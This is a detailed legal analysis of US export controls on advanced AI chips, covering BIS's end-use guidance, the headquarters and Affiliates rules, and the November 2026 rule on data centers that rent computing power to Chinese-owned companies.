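An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run around 8,000 H100s. By this measure, Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease in Johor would have warranted closer scrutiny.

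BIS suggests that a cloud provider also attest that it does not provide chips for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. This goes further than the license requirement, because it rules out such training whatever the model is for. A supplier that insists on the attestation imposes the broad reading of the policy statement by contract. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) predicted that suppliers would question foreign data centers more closely because they worried about appearing to ignore a high probability of a violation.

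### Blacklisting without a violation

A foreign company can be put on the Entity List even if it breaks no rule. In the policy statement, BIS warns that it may list foreign parties for training models on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau if those models "could support" WMD or military-intelligence end uses. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this risk extends to companies that lack the required knowledge and to companies whose training has no other connection to the EAR.

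This warning may worry a cloud provider more than the license requirement does. BIS would need evidence of the provider's knowledge to show a violation, but it could list the provider under this policy just by concluding that the model could be useful for a prohibited purpose, which is true of many capable models.

### What an exporter can know about a general-purpose model

Suppose the Johor operator plans to rent its chips to a Beijing company that will train a large model. What the supplier knows about the tenant when it ships could range widely:

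| What the supplier knows | Does it know of a prohibited purpose? |
|---|---|
| The tenant has a contract to build the model for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. | Yes. |
| The model will process radar data, and its only customer designs missiles. | Probably, because a missile end use is highly likely. |
| The tenant sells a chatbot to the public, and some army units subscribe. | Unclear. The units may have nothing to do with intelligence or WMD. |
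| The tenant will publish the model for anyone to download. | Not of any particular use, although a military agency may well try it. |

Most commercial training resembles the last two cases, where a purpose test can cover almost nothing or almost everything. If the exporter must know that a particular model will serve a particular prohibited purpose, the control will catch almost nobody, because a tenant with such a client has a strong reason to hide it. If it is enough that some military agency will probably use the model eventually, the control will cover nearly all advanced training for Chinese companies, and asking about purpose becomes pointless. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* described a similar debate over whether the end-use bans for chip sales to China were too weak or so strong that they made sales effectively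 impossible.

The wording of § 744.22 gives some support to both a broad and a narrow reading. It requires a license even when an item is intended only "in part" for military intelligence, which favors the broad reading. But the definition of a military-intelligence end use requires work on munitions or similar items, and a general-purpose chatbot is neither. BIS could instead rely on who the end user is, but if an intelligence agency receives only the finished model, it is debatable whether the chips were intended for that agency. The policy statement treats the model's use as the chips' use without explaining why.

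BIS has applied purpose tests to general-purpose products before. Its 2003 *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* gives examples of military uses for ordinary microprocessors, including cruise missiles and targeting radar. Purpose is easier to judge in those cases because the processor usually goes to whoever builds or operates the weapon, so the buyer's business is good evidence of the intended use. A training chip stays in the data center, but copies of the model can reach an army years later without the supplier or operator knowing.

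In its industry guidance, BIS says that China uses advanced chips to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that Chinese companies have sought access to such chips through data centers abroad. This is a good reason to worry about large amounts of computing power, but it does not show that any given commercial model is likely to serve those military uses.

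In the policy statement, BIS says only that training "has the potential" to enable prohibited uses, while the legal standard is a high probability. In a third document published that day, which Hughes Hubbard also describes, BIS said there was a "high probability" that producing certain Chinese-made AI chips had required a US license, and it warned companies worldwide against using them. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the day's guidance documents give exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. That is plausible for the Chinese chips, but a supplier can learn little from a general warning about AI training about what one tenant will do with its model.

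### After the November 2026 rule

The guidance appears to remain in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not list withdrawing the guidance among the changes in the summary of its remote access rule, which describes the new control on data centers as "a logical extension of existing controls".

Under the new control, § 744.24, the license requirement depends mainly on who gets the computing power and how much, rather than on what a model is for. BIS justifies the control by citing models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence activities, so the exporter does not need to know any particular model's purpose. The one major exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores.

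A model's purpose can still trigger a license requirement below the new rule's threshold. For example, a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka would stay under the limit if its only restricted customer were a Beijing company renting 600 H100s. The supplier of those chips would then need a license under the catch-all controls only if it knew that the model would serve a prohibited purpose.

Parts of the older guidance are out of date. The fourth due diligence step does not mention Malaysia or the other four countries that BIS added to its license requirement in November. One red flag in Supplement No. 3 concerns cloud providers that help foreign companies train models classified under ECCN 4E091, an entry that no longer exists.

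## Licenses triggered by who owns the user

Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in", a D:5 country or Macau. This test applies anywhere in the world, whatever the company plans to do with the chips, so suppliers have to find out who owns their customers.

### Why location was not enough

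The October 2022 chip rule mainly restricted shipments to China. A Chinese cloud company could still have a Singapore subsidiary buy H100s and install them in Singapore, and the parent company's engineers could use them from China over the internet. The seller generally needed no license unless it knew that the chips would go on to China or serve a prohibited purpose.

In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the location-based requirement to many more countries, including the United Arab Emirates but not Singapore or Malaysia. The longer list therefore would not have stopped this arrangement, but the headquarters test did.

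Even when a license was required because of location, ownership affected the chance of getting one. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, BIS would presume approval for most buyers in the newly added countries that were not under an arms embargo, but presume denial if the buyer was a restricted company. Two data centers in Dubai ordering the same servers could face opposite presumptions if only one of the buyers was a restricted company.

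The test now matters most in countries such as Japan, where location alone does not trigger a license requirement. In Singapore and Malaysia, the November 2026 rule requires a license for almost every buyer without a US headquarters or parent.

### How the test moved

BIS first placed the headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3), among its controls on end uses and end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips, the ".a" class that includes the H100. BIS moved the test for those chips into the new requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). Baker McKenzie notes that the test for the weaker ".b" class stayed in § 744.23(a)(3).

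The move also made the test stricter for sellers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that § 744.23 required a license only if the seller had knowledge that the chips were for a restricted company. Section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so a seller can break the rule without that knowledge. Suppose a distributor ignores no warning signs and sells H100s to a Tokyo company that has forged its ownership records. The distributor would have been safe under the 2023 wording, but not under § 742.6. The older wording would still have protected it if it had sold ".b" chips instead. BIS amended § 742.6 again in November 2026, so this analysis needs checking against the current text.

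In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. By then, the headquarters test for the most powerful chips existed only in a provision that this rule had rewritten, so some companies wondered whether BIS had stopped enforcing the test too.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office added to the confusion by finding that the non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, so the decision probably had little practical effect.

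### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still enforced the 2023 requirement for the strongest chips. The non-enforcement policy applied only to chips that were not for restricted companies. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered computers and other products containing those chips. BIS restated the test as current law in November, when it formally rescinded the worldwide requirement.

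Under the May guidance, "bona fide operators of data centers" that otherwise comply with the EAR also do not have to "cease the ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their AI chips "until further notice from BIS". Without this provision, an operator that learned its supplier had lacked a license might have violated General Prohibition Ten just by keeping its servers running.

BIS did not define "bona fide". The term might cover a Chinese-owned operator that bought the chips itself, or only a company that received them without knowing there was a problem. BIS also did not say how long the reprieve would last. Lenders have a further reason for caution because General Prohibition Ten covers financing, which the reprieve does not mention.

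The reprieve does not excuse the original seller. BIS referred readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes that referral as a possible sign of closer enforcement. An operator that wants more chips must also follow the current rules, including the new controls on data centers with restricted customers.

### The dispute over an enforcement gap

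On May 29, two days before the guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The memo alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced AI chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, made a similar case in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). It argued that the 2025 announcement had created a loophole that might have let American companies sell large numbers of chips to Chinese subsidiaries for over a year. Its evidence was a surge in orders from Southeast Asia and the reprieve itself, which it took as a sign that unlicensed sales had occurred. FDD wants the Commerce Department to start cutting off Chinese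 companies' access to any chips they obtained unlawfully.

BIS maintains that the requirement has applied continuously since November 2023. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, although Beijing criticized it. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that members of the U.S. administration argued that week over whether their policy had opened a loophole.

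BIS has the stronger legal argument, because the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule and a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The critics have a stronger case on enforcement, because BIS created the doubt and took more than a year to resolve it. A company could plausibly have misread the policy during that time.

The number of chips that reached restricted companies in that time is unknown. The surge in orders is weak evidence because data center construction was booming generally at the time, and BIS could have offered the reprieve as a precaution. Tech Times reports a gap of nearly 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

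### The Entity List and separate subsidiaries

The headquarters test covers a whole class of companies but only certain advanced chips and products that contain them, while an Entity List entry applies to one named party but can cover everything subject to the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes the government to list foreign parties that it determines threaten national security and foreign policy.

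BIS can add a party without advance notice or public comment. A listed party can then ask for removal, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours of paperwork. Alibaba could use this procedure to contest the listing of Apex.

BIS has traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiaries as legally distinct, so a listing did not automatically cover them. Under this standard, BIS had to name Speedmatrix separately from Megaspeed to cover both. Exporters still have to look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. But a subsidiary that keeps the goods for itself can buy items that its parent cannot.

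### The Affiliates Rule

BIS closed this route on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company they owned at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. It added their stakes together, so a company was covered if one listed party owned 30 percent and another owned 25 percent. The rule also applied to owners on BIS's Military End-User List and to owners sanctioned under certain programs.

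ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* describes how BIS interpreted it:

- Control without 50 percent ownership was not enough, but a large minority stake or shared board members were red flags.
- The restrictions extended to a listed company's foreign branches, such as a Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia.
- A license applicant that could not establish the ownership percentages had to explain what it had done to find them.

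The rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, BIS suspended it for one year, starting November 10, 2025. In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. The same day, China announced that it would suspend its export restrictions on 16 US entities for another two months, and linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in force, but it will take effect again in January unless BIS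 extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

### Three ownership cases

Suppose three companies each want to install H100s in Osaka, Japan, where location alone does not trigger a license requirement. The last column of the table applies if the Affiliates Rule is back in effect and the Chinese owner is on the Entity List.

| Customer | Does the headquarters test require a license? | Would the Affiliates Rule cover it? |
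|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company that a Chinese company wholly owns | Yes | Yes |
| A joint venture with a 49 percent Chinese stake and a Japanese majority owner | Probably not, but BIS has left room for doubt | No, unless other listed parties own at least 1 percent |
| A company that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent | Depends on what counts as its headquarters | No, because it has no listed owner |

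A wholly owned subsidiary is the easy case. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, even if that chain runs through holding companies in several countries. The license requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, not where it is incorporated. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

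The Affiliates Rule would affect the subsidiary's other purchases. While the rule is suspended, the subsidiary of a listed company can generally buy an ordinary laptop without a license if it will not pass the laptop to its parent. If the rule returns, that purchase could need a license too.

The headquarters test is hard to apply to the joint venture because it gives no ownership percentage. Neither the May 2026 guidance nor BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) defines "ultimate parent". A Japanese partner with 51 percent of the shares and control of the board is the obvious candidate, but Baker McKenzie says lawyers have wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. In the guidance, BIS refers to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in restricted countries. The plural may only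 match "entities". If BIS meant that one entity can have several ultimate parents, a Chinese partner that can appoint the chief executive or veto the budget might also count as one, and a venture split 50–50 would be harder still to classify.

Under the Affiliates Rule, a listed party's 49 percent stake in a venture falls below the 50 percent limit, though it is still a red flag. If another listed party owned 1 percent, the total would reach 50 percent and the rule would cover the venture.

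The 2023 FAQs and the 2026 guidance do not explain whether a company's headquarters is its registered office, the place where its executives make decisions or the place where most of its employees work. Suppose a Beijing AI developer sets up a Singapore holding company above its Chinese business and moves its chief executive and 20 employees there, while another 500 engineers stay in Beijing. The ultimate parent is now registered in Singapore. If a registered office were enough, Chinese companies could avoid the test just by registering a parent company abroad, so a supplier would be unwise to rely on that reading.

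A company that has moved its management and most of its staff has a much better argument, even if its founders are Chinese citizens, because the test concerns where companies have their headquarters and does not mention the nationality of individual shareholders. Shareholders can still matter to a supplier's checks. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ultimate beneficial ownership, which can lead to a person as well as a company. The remote access rule also requires checks for ownership or control by "persons in" D:5 countries, so a founder who still lives in Beijing would be relevant, although living there would not by itself make the company restricted. Moving its headquarters does not remove a company from the Entity List.

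Ownership can also change after delivery. If a Chinese company buys all the shares of a Japanese data center operator, the operator becomes a restricted company and its next order of AI chips needs a license. The chips it already has may not need one, because the same legal entity still has them after the share sale.

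## Licenses for data centers that rent computing power to restricted companies

Before November 19, 2026, a Chinese-owned company that needed a license to buy H100s for a site in Osaka could generally rent the same chips from a Japanese data center without a license. The remote access rule prevents much of this unlicensed renting by controlling the data center's own supply of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chips. Unusually, BIS adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think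 tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

### Three advisory opinions on cloud computing

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a question about how its regulations apply to a particular business. The January 2009 opinion concerned grid and cloud computing, in which customers run calculations on a provider's machines. BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover rented computing power, because they control goods, software and technology, and a provider that only performs calculations sends its customer none of these.

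In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS applied similar reasoning to cloud companies' staff. These companies employ engineers from many countries, who may see customers' data while maintaining the servers. BIS said the provider was not the exporter of that data and so did not need deemed-export licenses for those engineers. In a third opinion, in 2014, BIS again found no export when customers use software over a network without downloading it, but none of the three opinions concerned AI.

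The November 2026 rule narrows this position considerably but does not abandon it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting out computing power still appears to be a service outside the EAR, but BIS regulates it indirectly through the chips that a data center needs to provide it.

### When a shipment needs a license

The new control is § 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a license under it if all of these are true:

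1. The supplier is exporting, reexporting or transferring a covered AI chip or computer, or related software or technology.
2. It knows that the item will go to a data center that gives restricted companies direct or indirect access to computing power.
3. That access exceeds 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones.
4. The computing power is not for a commercial recommender system.

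The first element covers chips under 3A090 and computers under 4A090, as Morrison Foerster explain. It also covers products that contain these chips but have a different main classification. Servers with encryption features, for example, can fall under information security entries, where a ".z" ending marks the AI chips inside. The control does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, when it is sold separately. It does cover the weaker ".b" chips, so an operator cannot avoid § 744.24 by buying them instead of H100s.

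The EAR's usual broad definition of knowledge applies. As with the catch-all controls, whether the supplier needs a license depends on what it knows when it ships. If the operator later takes on Chinese customers, it may need its own license.

The most obvious form of *indirect* access is through a reseller, such as a Thai cloud company that rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and resells the capacity to a customer in Shenzhen. The control also applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. The word "for" probably covers a Singapore contractor that trains a model on a Beijing company's behalf, even if nobody in Beijing logs in.

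The license requirement depends on what the data center does, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not say that the new chips must serve restricted companies. Suppose the Osaka operator already rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company and orders 100 more chips for a Japanese university. Read literally, BIS's description requires a license for the university's chips too, because they are going to a data center that provides significant computing power to a restricted company. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving restricted companies from separate facilities.

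The data center can be in any country outside the United States. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new restrictions apply to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but BIS's text covers data centers "wherever located".

A supplier also cannot rely on the de minimis rule. Suppose a Korean manufacturer sells the Osaka operator a $20 million prefabricated data center module containing $3 million of American-made AI chips. The controlled American content is 15 percent, which would normally be too little to bring the module under the EAR. But for § 744.24, the chips count as if the manufacturer had shipped them separately, as long as there is knowledge of the prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

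BIS reviews applications case by case. In January 2026 it kept a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, for sales of H200-class chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, a Chinese subsidiary in Osaka that wants to use 1,000 H200s now has a better chance if a Japanese operator buys them and rents them to it. BIS may still refuse most such applications, but the rule is too new to know.

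### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips that it takes to pass the threshold depends on the model. Nvidia's data sheet for the B200, a newer chip than the H100, gives 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, and 12 million divided by 36,000 is about 333. The same calculation for three generations of Nvidia chips gives these results:

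| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

At the price in Speedmatrix's order, 95 H100 servers would cost about $23 million. They would draw roughly one megawatt, which is small for a commercial data center. Speedmatrix's H100 order alone was about 25 times the threshold, assuming eight chips per server. BIS set the threshold as a fixed amount of TPP, so fewer chips will fit under it as chips improve.

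TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long a customer rents them. A customer that uses 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds 12 million TPP, while one that uses 700 for a year stays under it despite getting about 250 times as much computing done. The threshold is therefore simple to check against an inventory of chips but a poor measure of how much work a restricted company can do.

It is also unclear how cloud companies that rent by the hour should count chips. If two Chinese customers use the same 500 H100s, one by day and the other by night, the operator could count 500 chips or 1,000, and only 1,000 is over the threshold. Counting 500 seems more natural, since the data center never provides more than 500 chips' worth of computing power at once.

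### One customer or all of them together

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in Osaka. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have about 14.2 million. The operator's next shipment of chips may need a license, depending on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted companies combined.

BIS's explanation of the rule uses both the singular and the plural. It refers to significant computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country when describing the new requirement, but to "companies" when describing later changes of use and existing services. The law firms' summaries also differ, with Wiley using the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural.

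The threshold more likely applies to all restricted customers combined than to each one separately. It is set in "aggregate" TPP, and Morrison Foerster describe it as applying to access at a data center or a group of linked ones, with no separate allowance for each customer. Their suggestion about separate facilities also treats restricted companies as one group. A separate allowance would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because an operator could devote a whole building to Chinese customers as long as none of them rented more than 757 H100s.

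The rule's purpose, as well as its wording, supports counting each customer separately. BIS justifies the control by the danger of advanced models, and three companies with 300 chips each cannot train the model that one company could train with 900. But if an operator relies on this argument and is wrong, every shipment since then may have broken the law. Until BIS clarifies the point, it is safer to count all restricted customers together. Operators can ask BIS for clarification in comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

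### Linked data centers

Data centers count together toward the threshold if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, two sites in Osaka and Tokyo that each rent 500 H100s to a Beijing company provide about 7.9 million TPP apiece, which is under the threshold. If the operator runs them as one system, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the requirement applies.

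Almost all data centers have some network connection to each other, so a connection alone cannot be enough to treat them as one. The decision is harder when a large cloud company runs many sites through a single control system that moves customers' work to wherever there is room. Such a company may have to add up its restricted customers across a whole region.

The rule is weaker against a customer that spreads its rentals over several operators. A Beijing company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers and have 7,500 in total, about 119 million TPP. If it connected them with its own software to train one model, they might count as linked, since Morrison Foerster includes digital links in the definition. The operators might not know about each other, though, and without knowledge their suppliers would not need a license. Training one model across distant sites is slow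 and difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running finished models and doing small experiments are much easier to divide among sites.

### What a company can train below the threshold

One way to estimate how much the threshold limits a restricted company is to calculate how much computing it could do with 758 H100s in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so we assume that they achieve 40 percent of this rate.

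758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using 333 B200s gives almost the same result, because TPP already allows for their higher speed. Training at 8 bits could roughly double it.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The 90-day run on 758 H100s is about one forty-third of that, and at the same pace those chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. By outside estimates, the largest training runs had already passed that figure in 2025.

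A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in the model for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By this rule, 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model with 26 billion weights, which is small by the standards of late 2026, on 15 trillion tokens.

But some Chinese developers have built strong models with little more. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At that pace, 758 chips could train it in about five months. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb. The same chips could do that in under four months. Both were among the best models that anyone could download when they came out. These figures cover only the final training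 runs, and the experiments before them can take at least as much computing power.

So the threshold of 12 million TPP rules out training a frontier model in one data center but allows a company to train a competent model. It restricts other work even less. Adapting an existing model to a new task, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, usually takes a fraction of the computing power. A company can also serve many users within the limit. In a 24-hour period in February 2025, DeepSeek ran its entire public service on an average of about 227 eight-chip H800 servers. An operator could rent a restricted company 94 such servers, about two-fifths of that number, and stay under the threshold.

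The threshold fits poorly with BIS's stated aim of controlling computing power at a level that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A much lower threshold would have fit better, but it would also have required data centers to investigate customers with a few dozen chips.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online stores and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or posts to show each user. These systems can use large numbers of AI chips, and Chinese companies run them for customers around the world. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems from § 744.24 because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

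The exception depends on what the customer runs, which the operator may not be able to see. A customer can switch the same H100 from ranking videos to training a chatbot within a day. Some recommender systems also now have much in common with language models, and a company could train one model to do both jobs.

Suppose a Chinese video company rents 900 H100s in Osaka and uses 600 for recommendations and 300 for a chatbot. If the operator can leave the recommender chips out of its count, the remaining 300 are below the threshold. If the company then switches those 600 to the chatbot during a quiet month, the data center starts providing about 14.2 million TPP of ordinary computing power. That looks like a change of use that needs a license, even though no chip has moved and the contract may be unchanged. An operator that relies on the exception would be wise to write its terms into the contract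 and require notice of any change of use.

### Chips that are already in place

Export controls normally apply when an item is exported or transferred. Many data centers had their chips long before November 2026, so BIS had to find a legal basis for regulating them.

For new business, BIS relied on the fact that a change of end use can count as an in-country transfer. Suppose an operator in Osaka installed 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them only to Japanese customers. In December 2026 it agrees to rent 1,000 to a Beijing company. The chips stay in place and the operator keeps them, but their end use has changed from serving ordinary customers to serving a restricted one on a large scale. BIS treats this as a transfer, so the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license.

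This approach is compatible with the old advisory opinions. BIS can still accept that the Beijing company receives only a service, because only the operator's use of its own chips has changed.

If the rental to the Beijing company began in 2025 and continues unchanged, it is hard to identify any export, reexport or transfer after the rule took effect, because nothing has moved and the use is the same. Section 744.24(b)(3) nevertheless gives such data centers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to keep providing the service. BIS says those that do not comply "face future export restrictions".

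BIS warns that an operator that misses the deadline may have trouble getting American goods in future, but it does not say here that the operator will have committed a violation. BIS can restrict an operator's access to those goods without proving a violation, for instance by adding the operator to the Entity List. The wording may reflect the limits of BIS's authority. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers by anyone, along with certain activities of US persons. It does not plainly allow BIS to require a license for the continued use of a chip by a foreign company that obtained it lawfully. A foreign operator that needs nothing more from American suppliers could reasonably argue that the 90-day provision does not bind it.

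Few operators are in that position. Most will want newer chips within a few years, and each shipment will need a license for as long as the data center provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. An operator whose original license limited remote access must still obey that condition under the new rule. If the original sale was unlawful, General Prohibition Ten may apply to anyone who knows it. BIS has made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If BIS is right about a given deployment, the operator may be subject to this prohibition, which is a more serious problem than a missed deadline.

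BIS says that operators must obtain a license within 90 days, but the normal process for deciding an application can also take 90 days, not counting pauses. An operator that applied on the first day could still have no answer by the February 17 deadline. A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

Challenging any of this in court would be difficult. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The act also exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual form of court review for agency actions. An operator could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under the act or violated the Constitution, but such cases are hard to win, especially for a foreign company. An operator's arguments may have more effect in the comment period or in a license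 application.

### Five countries where the chips themselves need a license

Whether Section 744.24 applies depends on a data center's customers. BIS separately added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced AI chips need a license. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, but BIS says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone who should not have them.

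The requirement is in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1). It has no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single H100. It also applies regardless of how the buyer's customers use the chips, and it covers transfers inside each country. A Malaysian company that sells its used H100 servers to another Malaysian company now needs BIS's permission, even if both are entirely Malaysian-owned. An operator that keeps its existing chips and uses them as before does not need a license under this provision.

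The same part of the rule restores an older requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced it with a worldwide requirement. BIS uses D:1 for countries that raise national security concerns and D:4 for those that raise missile technology concerns. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the new group of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

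The exemption for American companies and their foreign subsidiaries depends on reports to BIS. Stan writes that the American companies must file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning whoever supplies the chips. The supplier is more likely to be responsible, since it would otherwise need the license. When an American cloud company sends chips to its own subsidiary, it is also the supplier.

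The exemption applies to the company that receives or uses the chips, and the owner of the building does not seem to matter. An American cloud company that installs its servers in a Malaysian landlord's data center should therefore qualify, while a Malaysian cloud company that rents space from an American landlord should not.

Section 744.24 applies separately, even to a data center with an American parent company. The table shows how the two requirements combine, assuming the supplier knows who the customers are and the customers do not run recommender systems.

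| Who is receiving chips, and where | Restricted customers | License because of location? | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Johor | None | No, if the reports are filed | No |
| American cloud company in Johor | One, with 1,000 H100s | No, if the reports are filed | Yes |
| Singapore-owned operator in Johor | None | Yes | No |
| Singapore-owned operator in Johor | One, with 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
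| Japanese-owned operator in Osaka | One, with 600 H100s | No | No |
| Japanese-owned operator in Osaka | One, with 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |

BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule in their countries, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, tighter license requirements and a worse position in the US system of country groups.

### The Remote Access Security Act

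Congress could settle much of the doubt about existing services by giving BIS power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require a license when certain foreign persons use a controlled item over a network. BIS could then regulate existing and new rentals in the same way, without having to find a shipment or a change of use.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. On November 12, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this bill or a similar one was likely to advance. They favor some restrictions on China but warned that politicians had not thought through the consequences of such legislation. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill among coming legislation on December 4.

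The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House also passed an earlier version in September 2024, which lapsed when the Senate did not act on it. BIS's new rule already covers the largest rentals, which could make the bill seem less urgent. Still, two good arguments for passing the bill are the weakness of the 90-day provision and the number of chips that Chinese companies can still rent without anyone needing a license.

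### Data centers inside the United States

A Beijing company that cannot find enough chips to rent in Osaka can look for them in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover putting a chip in an American data center. The operator also does not export the chip by letting someone in Beijing use it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

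Under § 744.6, an American provider needs a license to support work that it knows is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also needs one to send the customer controlled technology or software. Neither rule would prevent a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia to train a commercial chatbot.

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and verify who they were, much as banks do, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers connected from. They would also have had to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or banned accounts in countries, or held by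 customers, linked to malicious cyber activity, but the rule itself would not have forbidden any rental.

BIS based the proposal on emergency economic powers and two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who used American cloud services. The second, from October 2023, added the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for those reports but left the 2021 order in place. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on either part.

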